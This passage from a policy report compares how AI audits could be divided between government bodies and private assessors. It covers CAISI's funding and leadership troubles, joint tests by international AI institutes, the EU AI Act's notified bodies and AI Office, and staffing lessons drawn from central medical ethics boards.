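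A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, the congressman who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, would give the centre $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that the centre needs more resources, partly because the experts it wants can easily earn more in the private sector.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

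Burns's removal came during a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. No private assessor has that power, but a government in a dispute with a developer is not neutral. An assessor who works for it may be pressured to find fault, or to find none once the two sides settle.

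In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By then the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress had begun to ask why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the critics were right without published reports.

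### Which audits a government should run itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments and private firms divide the work in nine older inspection regimes, eight American and one European. Six of them cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and large online platforms. The other three cover cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

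An audit can be split into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government can keep one of these jobs and leave the rest to others. In the United States, for example, private bodies collect and judge the evidence on whether radio devices are safe, and the government checks those bodies.

Their reasoning then has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, checking the company's claims is expensive, or the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit calls for a public body or an expert whom the public body appoints.
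2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits to do and little of the evidence is secret.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Applied to AI, this means governments would run the tests in which specialists use special tools or access to a model's internal workings to try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Private firms could carry out governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, supervised by a public body. California's laws and the FRONTIER Act leave more to private assessors. Under the federal bill, a licensed IVO would also do the sensitive testing.

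Stein and colleagues rated each of the nine regimes from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the ratings. The factors are the four that make an audit critical, plus market concentration, specialised skills and public attention. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, and accounting and radio devices 1.43. Governments did more of the auditing themselves in the high-scoring industries.

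Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86. At the bottom it would resemble credit ratings, which private firms largely handle, and at the top it would score above nuclear cybersecurity. The method therefore can't settle the argument for someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous. It also describes who audits what in each industry but doesn't measure whether the arrangement works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge.

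### How many people a public body needs

Stein and colleagues estimated capacity by dividing the number of government staff who audit each American industry by the industry's revenue, then scaling the result to the $25 billion American generative AI industry of 2024. Aviation, for instance, has about 1,800 such staff and $63 billion in revenue, or 29 staff per billion dollars. At that ratio, an industry the size of AI would have roughly 720.

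| Type of audit | Actual government staff | Staff scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, accounting | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a government directly involved in critical AI audits would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction like the United States or the European Union. The nuclear figure is the least reliable because it scales up a team of about 40 more than thirtyfold, based on a rough estimate of a very small market. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits. If AI revenue grew fourfold, the aviation ratio would give a staff of 2,400 to 3,600, even if the same few developers released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues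 acknowledge this problem and call their estimates rough.

For their second estimate, they asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each part of an audit would take. The specialists expected that, if the risks proved critical, four demanding kinds of test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month, for every new model or major update. These were expert attacks on safeguards, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities with extensive tools, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its effects on society.

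All four would take between 40 and 400 person-months per model. An institute with 100 people has 1,200 person-months a year, so it could run the full set on 30 models at the low estimate but only three at the high one. In either case, nobody would be left to build new tests. The high estimate suggests that even UK AISI, which has a larger budget than its American counterpart, could not examine every important model thoroughly.

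### What has happened since 2024

Britain's experience supports part of the argument. Its government recruited more than 100 specialists within three years, at salaries far below those of AI companies, and they found problems that the developers then worked to fix. Anthropic's decision to share Mythos also suggests that a developer will trust a state institute with a model it considers too dangerous to release.

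Stein and colleagues recommended that public bodies run the tests that need the most inside access to a developer, and expected governments to have mandates and security clearances. Developers have instead offered such access to organisations outside government. Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access, and OpenAI agreed to show Apollo training data and checkpoints. As of May, UK AISI's researchers had learned nothing about how developers train leading models.

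The framework also treats public bodies as highly independent because they don't sell their services to the companies they audit. But events in Washington suggest that governments can interfere with their work. The White House can remove CAISI's director, and a change of policy can stop its publications. A private assessor with several donors may be better protected from a government, even if it is more exposed to a developer.

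Public attention hasn't reliably increased the institutes' capacity either, though Stein and colleagues hoped it would. Americans heard at least as much about AI incidents in 2026 as the British did, but CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million.

### Ten institutes, three joint tests

Other governments have founded similar institutes, but most cannot match Britain's spending. They can save money by testing together. A network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

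For *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Sumaya Nur Adan of Oxford University and six colleagues used the published reports on the three joint exercises. They recorded whether each of the ten members led an exercise, designed new parts of it or ran any models. The United States missed the third exercise, so there are 29 records rather than 30. The table counts only the exercises in which the reports describe a role for the member.

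| Members | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

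The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The first exercise was a pilot in which the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The report mentions "input" from other members but doesn't name those members.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two open-weight models on its own platform. Other institutes supplied people who could read the answers, and Kenya's staff judged and analysed those in Kiswahili. This was a sensible way to pool resources, since the institutes needed only one platform and Singapore didn't have to hire speakers of every language.

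By the third exercise, on AI agents, Kenya was doing more of the design. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. France's was the only other non-leading institute to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Singapore's platform and scored them with its own instruments. The reports document no model runs by Kenya in any exercise.

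Low national income cannot fully explain this, because Canada has no recorded runs either. Canada or Kenya may have preferred the jobs they did, and the reports may leave out some of the members' work. Adan and colleagues treat a missing record as unreported work, not as proof that nobody did it.

Relying on the lead institute's instruments had a drawback. In the third exercise, an AI model scored the agents' behaviour and human reviewers checked the scores. The model and the reviewers disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they had any control over the scoring system. The study can't show that this division of labour caused the errors.

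### Designing a test without controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Kenya gained some design authority by writing the fraud tasks, although others still set the scoring rules. There is no record of it gaining infrastructure authority.

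Suppose a developer updates its model a month after a joint test, and Kenyan banks then report more convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili. Kenya's institute would already have suitable test tasks. But if it could not run the model, it would have to ask Singapore to repeat the test, and Singapore might have other priorities. A regional body in this position can contribute to others' assessments but cannot follow up a local problem on its own.

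Twelve African evaluation projects in the same study show a similar pattern. Teams that designed their own evaluations but relied on outside infrastructure were at most partly independent. The only two projects that the study rates as highly independent controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues note that this link follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

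Those two teams needed little equipment. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, paid for by a foundation grant. A South African team combined university computers with commercial cloud services. Gemma 2, one of the models in the second joint exercise, has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes in the usual format and fit on a single high-end processor. A regional body could rent enough computing power to test such a model itself.

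Computing power does not help evaluators test an unreleased commercial model if the developer refuses access. None of the twelve African projects documents access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the release decision. A regional body would need its own agreement with each developer, or a joint agreement that gave every member access in its own right.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring. They also want participants to have direct access to models and computing power on written terms lasting several years, and to be free to publish separately and reuse the tests they helped to build. The main drawback is security, because an unreleased model could be stolen, or the test questions leaked, from any institute with direct access. Developers would therefore probably resist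 giving all ten members the same access.

Sharing finished tests would be easier and could save a lot of work. If each of the ten institutes had one team that needed five months to build a test like Zero Energy, each would build about 2.4 tests a year but could have up to 24 by sharing. They would have to keep the tests out of developers' training data, and the institutes would probably have to keep the most sensitive ones, such as those based on classified knowledge of weapons, to themselves. A member with its own computing power could run the shared tests whenever a new open-weight model appeared.

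## The EU's national assessors and its central AI Office

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some assessment compulsory and divides the work within Europe between regional notified bodies and a central AI Office. The notified bodies, most of them private organisations that a member state has approved, assess certain high-risk AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for all 27 states.

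Lawmakers changed both structures in July 2026, before most of the rules on high-risk systems had taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules, simplified the approval of notified bodies and gave the AI Office more to supervise.

### When a provider may assess its own system

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The assessment is mainly an audit, though the assessor may also run tests.

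A system can be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment. It can also be high-risk because it is, or helps to keep safe, a product such as a medical device that already needs outside assessment under another EU law. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) assigns the assessment as follows:

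| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric, without those standards | A notified body |
| Biometric, for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A public authority takes the notified body's place |
| Other listed uses, such as education and employment | The provider |
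| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body |

Most of the listed uses therefore need no outside assessor. A company that sells software for sorting job applications checks it alone, even if thousands of employers use it. A company that sells software for recognising faces in a crowd needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write to show providers how to comply. These standards are late. Until they arrive, biometrics companies have to use notified bodies, which are also behind schedule.

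The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have "adequate capacities and resources". A shortage of assessors could therefore keep self-assessment in place for hiring or education even if it worked badly.

For AI in products, the law covering the product largely decides whether the AI system is high-risk and who assesses it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach takes too little account of risks specific to AI. If a product needs no outside assessment under its own law, it is usually not classed as high-risk, even if the manufacturer has added AI whose behaviour is hard to predict. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an interest in outside assessment, but the gap they describe follows from how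 the Act classifies products.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, although changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. That timetable suits a hospital scanner better than a system whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

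### Who approves the assessors, and who pays them

Each member state must have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the assessors established there. An applicant specifies the kinds of AI it can assess and supplies a certificate from the national accreditation body if it has one. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other states. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no accreditation certificate. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work as a notified body. The Commission can later investigate the body's competence and can itself withdraw the designation if the state fails to act.

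A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. AEF-1 does not expressly require independence from competitors. Notified bodies may not sell consultancy that could conflict with their judgement. They also need liability insurance and permanent access to enough technical, scientific, legal and administrative staff.

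The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the reliance on private bodies with contractual ties to the companies they assess. Like an IVO, a notified body may hesitate to fail a client it wants to keep.

The Act makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient assessor. Notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, so a provider cannot easily hide an earlier failure. A notified body that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

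### One approval, 27 countries

A provider that meets the Act's requirements can sell its system anywhere in the EU, and according to Osborne Clarke's text, it can choose any notified body designated for that kind of system. A start-up in Lisbon can therefore hire an assessor in Helsinki and sell the certified system in Vienna. If a small country's authority designated assessors quickly, they could attract clients from across the EU.

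This also protects developers from a slow government at home, because they can use an assessor from another state if their own has approved none. Assessors, however, must apply in the state where they are established. A state that is late to approve them therefore keeps its own assessors out of the market and lengthens the queue for those in other states.

### Late states and postponed rules

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Most were behind schedule one week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. By 17 June 2026, nine states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Another 12 were partly ready and six had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the AI Act.

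Some large states were late. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act member state transposition status tracker 2026* (2026), which is anonymous and so a weaker source, listed France, Germany and the Netherlands among 18 states that in April were still drafting or consulting, or had published nothing useful. It counted Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Finland as finished or nearly so, with Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain close behind. Those nine states would match the Future of Life Institute's total for June.

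Few, if any, notified bodies had been designated under the AI Act by December 2026. DEKRA, a German testing company, had made the most visible progress. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* described it in spring as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms an assessor's competence, but the assessor can't issue certificates under the Act until a notifying authority designates it.

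The amendment postponed the start of the rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in national preparations for conformity assessment as one reason.

It also tried to speed up designation. Where the relevant product law allows it, an assessor can now use one application and one procedure to seek designation under both that law and the AI Act. A new list of codes defines what each body may assess: 11 codes for regulated products, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology, such as generative AI or systems that process images. A body designated for image analysis could not automatically assess a chatbot, so only some of the notified bodies will be able to assess a particular system.

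Existing notified bodies for products also get a temporary power to assess AI in those products, if their current designation covers independence and competence. The EU's preamble says this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. But the rules on AI in products only take effect in August 2028. A body still waiting for its designation in February 2028 could have uncertain legal authority to assess AI just as manufacturers are hurrying to get certificates.

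Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that the extra time is enough. In October 2025 it warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). It also complained about the cost of the specialists the Act requires and asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies. After lawmakers agreed on the amendment, Team-NB said designation might not start until early 2027, leaving less than two years to approve the bodies and assess the devices. It expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches and uneven practice between states.

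The amendment partly met one of Team-NB's requests, to build on existing approval procedures, by creating the single application. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation and public money, so its warnings are partly lobbying. But its members have been through a similar reform, and the record of that reform supports their concern about capacity.

### What happened with medical devices

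In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system. The EU responded by checking notified bodies more closely and, in 2017, adopting a stricter Medical Device Regulation, which required every existing body to apply for designation again.

More than 50 bodies could certify medical devices under the old rules in the late 2010s. When the new regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 were designated under it, partly because Britain's departure from the EU had removed some large ones. The Commission at one point expected 43 by the end of November, along with 12 designations under the separate law on diagnostic tests, according to Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR*. By October 2026 there were 51,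 so the EU took several years to return to roughly its earlier number.

Lawmakers had to keep moving the deadlines. The regulation should have applied from May 2020, but they delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the old rules were meant to leave the market or pass the new assessment by May 2024. In 2023, with thousands of certificates about to expire, lawmakers extended that deadline, subject to conditions, to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and to December 2028, 11 years after the law was passed, for others.

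Queues for product certificates remain long. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a software vendor, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a certificate takes more than 13 months. It also gives an estimate of more than 15,000 pending applications, or about 300 per body.

The vendor estimates that a technical assessment takes six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, which would be at most about a fifth of a 13-month wait. It blames most of the rest on incomplete files, questions to the manufacturer and time spent back in the queue. The vendor has a reason to emphasise this explanation because it sells software that checks files for gaps, but the EU's own reform addresses the same problem. From February 2027, binding rules will set maximum times and limit how often a body can pause the time limit to ask questions. From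 2028, each body must publish its median time.

Reliable figures for fees are harder to find. In 2021, before anyone had paid such a fee, the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act forecast that verification would cost the supplier of a high-risk system between €3,000 and €7,500. At an assumed rate of €200 an hour, the vendor's estimate of six to ten weeks of reviewer time for a medical device implies a fee of €48,000 to €80,000. A full device assessment covers much besides AI, so the AI part should cost less than that, but the Commission's forecast still looks low for anything complicated.

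The medical timetable also suggests that the AI timetable is tight. Notified bodies could apply under the new medical regulation from November 2017, and the first was designated 14 months later, in January 2019. If AI designation began in February 2027 and took as long, the first body would be ready in April 2028. A manufacturer that then waited 13 months would get its certificate in May 2029, nine months after the rules on AI in products begin.

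Several provisions could prevent this. The joint application should be faster for bodies that already have a designation, and some manufacturers can get certificates early under the temporary power. A product is also exempt from the new rules if the provider sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the deadline and does not significantly change the design. This exemption will shorten the first queue, but it gives manufacturers a reason to rush a design to market and then leave it unchanged.

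### A body in every state, or a few large ones

Small firms have the most to gain from an assessor nearby. A notified body writes its certificates in a language that the authorities in its own state understand, and a firm with ten employees may struggle to explain a technical file in a foreign language, while a large manufacturer already has staff who can. Notified bodies must take a provider's size into account and accept a simplified form for technical documents from small and medium-sized companies, and the Act calls for lower fees for small providers. But a body with a long queue still has a commercial reason to prefer a large client that will return with more products.

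The main cost of having many bodies is that each needs its own experts. Suppose that a tenth of the 15,000 pending medical applications involved AI, and that the AI part of each took a specialist two weeks. That would be 3,000 person-weeks, enough for about 65 specialists working for a year. The square-root staffing rule then gives these totals:

| Number of separate AI teams | Specialists needed |
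|---|---|
| 1 | 73 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 51, one in each medical notified body | 123 |

Fifty-one separate teams need about two-thirds more specialists than one pool does. The difference may be smaller in practice because providers can choose any notified body. If they move from busy bodies to idle ones, the separate teams start to work like a single pool. To do this, providers need to know where the queues are short, which the published waiting times should eventually show.

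Notified bodies can also share specialists by subcontracting. TÜV SÜD, another German testing company, has brought in QuantPi, whose platform measures an AI system's performance and gives statistical confidence limits without access to the model's internal workings or training data. TÜV SÜD says that few established procedures yet produce test results solid enough for a conformity assessment. If several notified bodies used the same specialist, none of them would have to develop these methods alone.

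The Act limits this kind of sharing. A subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, and the provider must agree to its use. The notified body stays fully responsible and needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. This prevents a body with no AI knowledge from passing on a subcontractor's report, but it also forces each notified body to hire at least a few of the scarce specialists.

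The other danger is uneven standards. Twenty-seven national authorities approve assessors whose certificates are valid across the EU, so the least careful authority can affect patients and consumers in every member state. The Act is meant to limit these differences through common requirements, a coordination group that all notified bodies must join, and the Commission's power to intervene.

A shortage of notified bodies would weaken that power. If a body loses its designation, its sound certificates stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body takes responsibility for the systems and completes its own assessment within 12 months. The national authority may extend the nine months. Most medical notified bodies say a certificate takes longer than 12 months. An authority with few alternatives would hesitate to withdraw a weak body's designation, just as American prosecutors hesitated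 to bring charges that might have destroyed KPMG.

A sensible compromise would keep small firms' first point of contact nearby and share scarce technical specialists across borders. The single market and the subcontracting rules already allow this, but the Act does not require it.

### What the AI Office supervises

The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and, if it poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk, but needs no certificate from a notified body before releasing it. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will.

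The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act*. Its powers increase in steps:

1. The Commission can demand documents and other information, and can fine a developer that supplies misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
2. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
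3. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

UK AISI has no powers comparable to the AI Office's, but the Office may still do less testing in practice because, under the Act, evaluation is meant for cases where documents are insufficient or a particular risk needs investigating. A developer could release several models without the Office examining any of them directly.

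The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It must adopt rules on how it selects them. Such appointments let a central body with legal authority use outside specialists without employing them permanently. METR, for example, has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office.

### How the amendment extended central supervision

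The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems as well as models. The Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first category because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. National authorities still supervise unrelated companies that only use ChatGPT. They also still supervise most AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

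For these systems, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations, which METR and Apollo could do only on terms the developers accepted. But the officials can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere. The Office can still order a company to provide access to its systems and explain them. It may appoint outside auditors, and it can recover the cost of supervision from a company that has broken the rules.

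The European Union also created a mixed form of assessment. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office becomes responsible for that assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays that body directly, but the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is inadequate.

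This separates paying an assessor from choosing one. A notified body that wants more work of this kind has to satisfy the Commission, so it has less reason to please the provider. For now the arrangement will apply mainly to biometric systems, because most other listed uses need no notified body and national authorities usually remain responsible for AI in products. The same method could work for audits of general-purpose models if lawmakers made such audits compulsory.

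### How many people the AI Office has

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission estimated that the Office's additional work under the draft amendment would need 53 full-time posts. It expected to fill 15 by moving existing staff, which left 38 to recruit or fund in some other way. The final law promises "adequate resources" without giving a number.

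The Commission expected national authorities to save money because they would no longer supervise these systems. Centralising the work should also spare 27 authorities from each learning how the same few chatbots work. But the extra posts are meant for supervising AI systems and running a test environment for companies, so they add little capacity for evaluating general-purpose models.

The AI Office would have fewer than 200 staff even if it added 53 people to its current 140, and many of them would not test models. Stein and colleagues thought close involvement in critical audits would take hundreds of audit staff, and at their high estimate, one full set of demanding tests would occupy 33 people for a year. The AI Office could appoint outside experts for this work, but it would compete with developers, nonprofits and other governments for the same few hundred specialists.

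## Local and central ethics boards in medical research

The European Commission expects that supervising the largest AI systems from one office will keep 27 national authorities from duplicating work, but the office is too new for anyone to have measured the saving. American medical research similarly moved from local to central review, and researchers measured the hours and days this saved.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) are committees that must approve most research on people before it starts. Congress created the requirement in 1974, two years after the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had not offered penicillin to Black men with syphilis in its long-running Tuskegee study. Each board has at least five members. They read a study's written plan, called the protocol, and check that it keeps risks low, selects participants fairly and gives people enough information to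 decide whether to take part. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or reject it.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) explains that boards traditionally belonged to the university or hospital that carried out the research. These local boards caused little trouble for a trial in a single hospital. But when 50 hospitals took part in a trial, up to 50 boards read the same protocol, and each could ask for different changes.

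### One study, 43 reviews

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an observational study, one that tested no new treatment, at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff still spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on ethics approval alone. That is 109 hours per clinic, or 117 working weeks in total, about four times the work that went into METR's November report on Anthropic.

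All 43 clinics belonged to one government department and followed the same federal rules, yet their ethics boards disagreed about how much review the study needed. At 31 clinics it went before the full board, at ten it got a faster review, one board exempted it, and another rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

About three-quarters of the 43 sites required at least one resubmission. Only 12%, or about five sites, asked for a change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the other requests concerned the wording of the consent form.

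This was one low-risk study, and repeated review may be more useful for a dangerous drug. The five or so substantive requests may also have been good. But the time the boards spent on wording suggests that local conditions did not explain most of the differences. Such differences can also do harm. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* points out that patients in the same trial may receive different consent forms for no ethical reason.

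### What the National Cancer Institute's board saved

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which funds much of America's cancer research, set up a central ethics board in 2001 for large, late-stage trials at many hospitals. Hospitals could choose whether to join. Those that did could replace a full review with a short local check of the central board's decision.

*Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals that had joined the central board with hospitals that had not. The study surveyed research staff and local board staff about the adult cancer trial they had most recently got approved, then used national average wages to estimate the cost of their hours. Hospitals that used the central board got approval 33.9 days sooner, and their research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on each initial review.

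*Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)* (Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner, 2009) reports a total saving of $717 per initial review. Of this, $321 came from research staff and $396 from local board staff, who could leave more of the work to lower-paid colleagues. The study found no significant saving on later amendments or yearly reviews.

These figures come from people's recollections. About 300 research staff (60% of those asked) and 50 boards (42%) replied. The hospitals chose whether to join, so those that did may already have been better organised. NCI paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

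Hospitals kept the savings while NCI paid for the central board:

| Item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Saved by hospitals' research staff (148 reviews × $321) | 47,500 |
| Saved by local boards (148 reviews × $396) | 58,600 |
| Spent by NCI on the central board | About 160,000 |
| Net cost to society | About 55,000 |

The central board therefore cost more than it saved, at least in staff time. It would have broken even at about 224 hospital reviews a month, 50% more than it had, if its costs had stayed the same. That is plausible because the board reads a new protocol once, however many hospitals use its decision.

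The calculation does not include the value of speed. With 148 reviews a month, each 34 days faster, hospitals saved about 5,000 days for a net cost of $55,000, or about $11 for each day sooner that a trial could start at one hospital. That looks like good value for cancer patients waiting to join a trial.

However, the 34 days do not include the central board's own review, which in 2007 took a median of 157 days from receiving a protocol to approving it. Until the board had finished, no hospital could open a trial, even those that did not use it, so its delays affected every hospital, whereas a local board's delays affect only one.

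NCI changed the procedure in May 2009. The board began its review while other preparations for the trial continued, and everyone agreed on deadlines in advance. The trial's lead researcher and statistician were available during the board's meeting to settle questions immediately, which had previously required an exchange of letters. The first nine reviews under the new procedure took a median of 45 days. AI assessors could easily copy this by asking a developer to have the engineers who built a safeguard present when the assessors discuss it.

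The National Cancer Institute (NCI) later made the central board solely responsible for the ethics review, and by 2017 hospitals used it for 96% of the trials they opened. NCI slides show that hospitals under the central board could adopt a major amendment to a trial within 24 to 48 hours, while those with local boards took 18 to 73 days on average, depending on the trial. In the slowest trial, 122 of the 919 hospitals still used their own boards.

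### A single board by law

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent organisation, announced in 2016 that most multi-site studies it funded would have to use a single board, and the policy took effect in January 2018. A similar rule has covered most multi-site research supported by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) since January 2020. The funding agency names the board, or the lead institution proposes one, according to the version of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative Research*.

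Trials without federal money are an exception. In *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, proposed a single-board requirement for the trials it oversees. But according to HHS's plan *Operation Trialblazer* (June 2026), the FDA is still considering such a rule, and each site in a privately funded trial may conduct its own review.

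Later evaluations mostly confirm that studies start sooner under central review. The University of Michigan's cancer centre compared 41 studies reviewed by outside central boards with 41 reviewed by the university's own board. Start-up took 79 working days with the central boards and 114 with the university's, according to the centre's report to the AACI, an association of American cancer centres. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

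An earlier analysis by the same centre, also for the AACI, found that the initial application took 32% less effort with a central board, but changes after approval took more. Each amendment that left the protocol unchanged took 42% more effort, and changes to the protocol took about 3% more. Much of the extra time was spent telling people about approvals and distributing documents.

Hospitals must also sign a reliance agreement, which sets out what the central board will do and what remains the hospital's job. StrokeNet, a network for trials of stroke treatments, has used a central board at the University of Cincinnati for more than ten years. *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first group of hospitals signed in a median of 27 days. When StrokeNet replaced the agreements in 2022 and 2023, hospitals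 took more than 100 days on average to sign the new ones. Many of the listed contacts were out of date, and hospitals felt no urgency because the old agreements were still valid.

The first reliance agreement can take much longer to arrange than later ones. In one trial of a medical device for children, approval through a reliance arrangement took 11 months at the first hospital and then about one month at each of the others, according to *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*. NIH paid for a master agreement called SMART IRB so that institutions would not have to negotiate new terms for each study. More than 1,300 institutions have joined, and any of them can rely on another member's board under the agreement.

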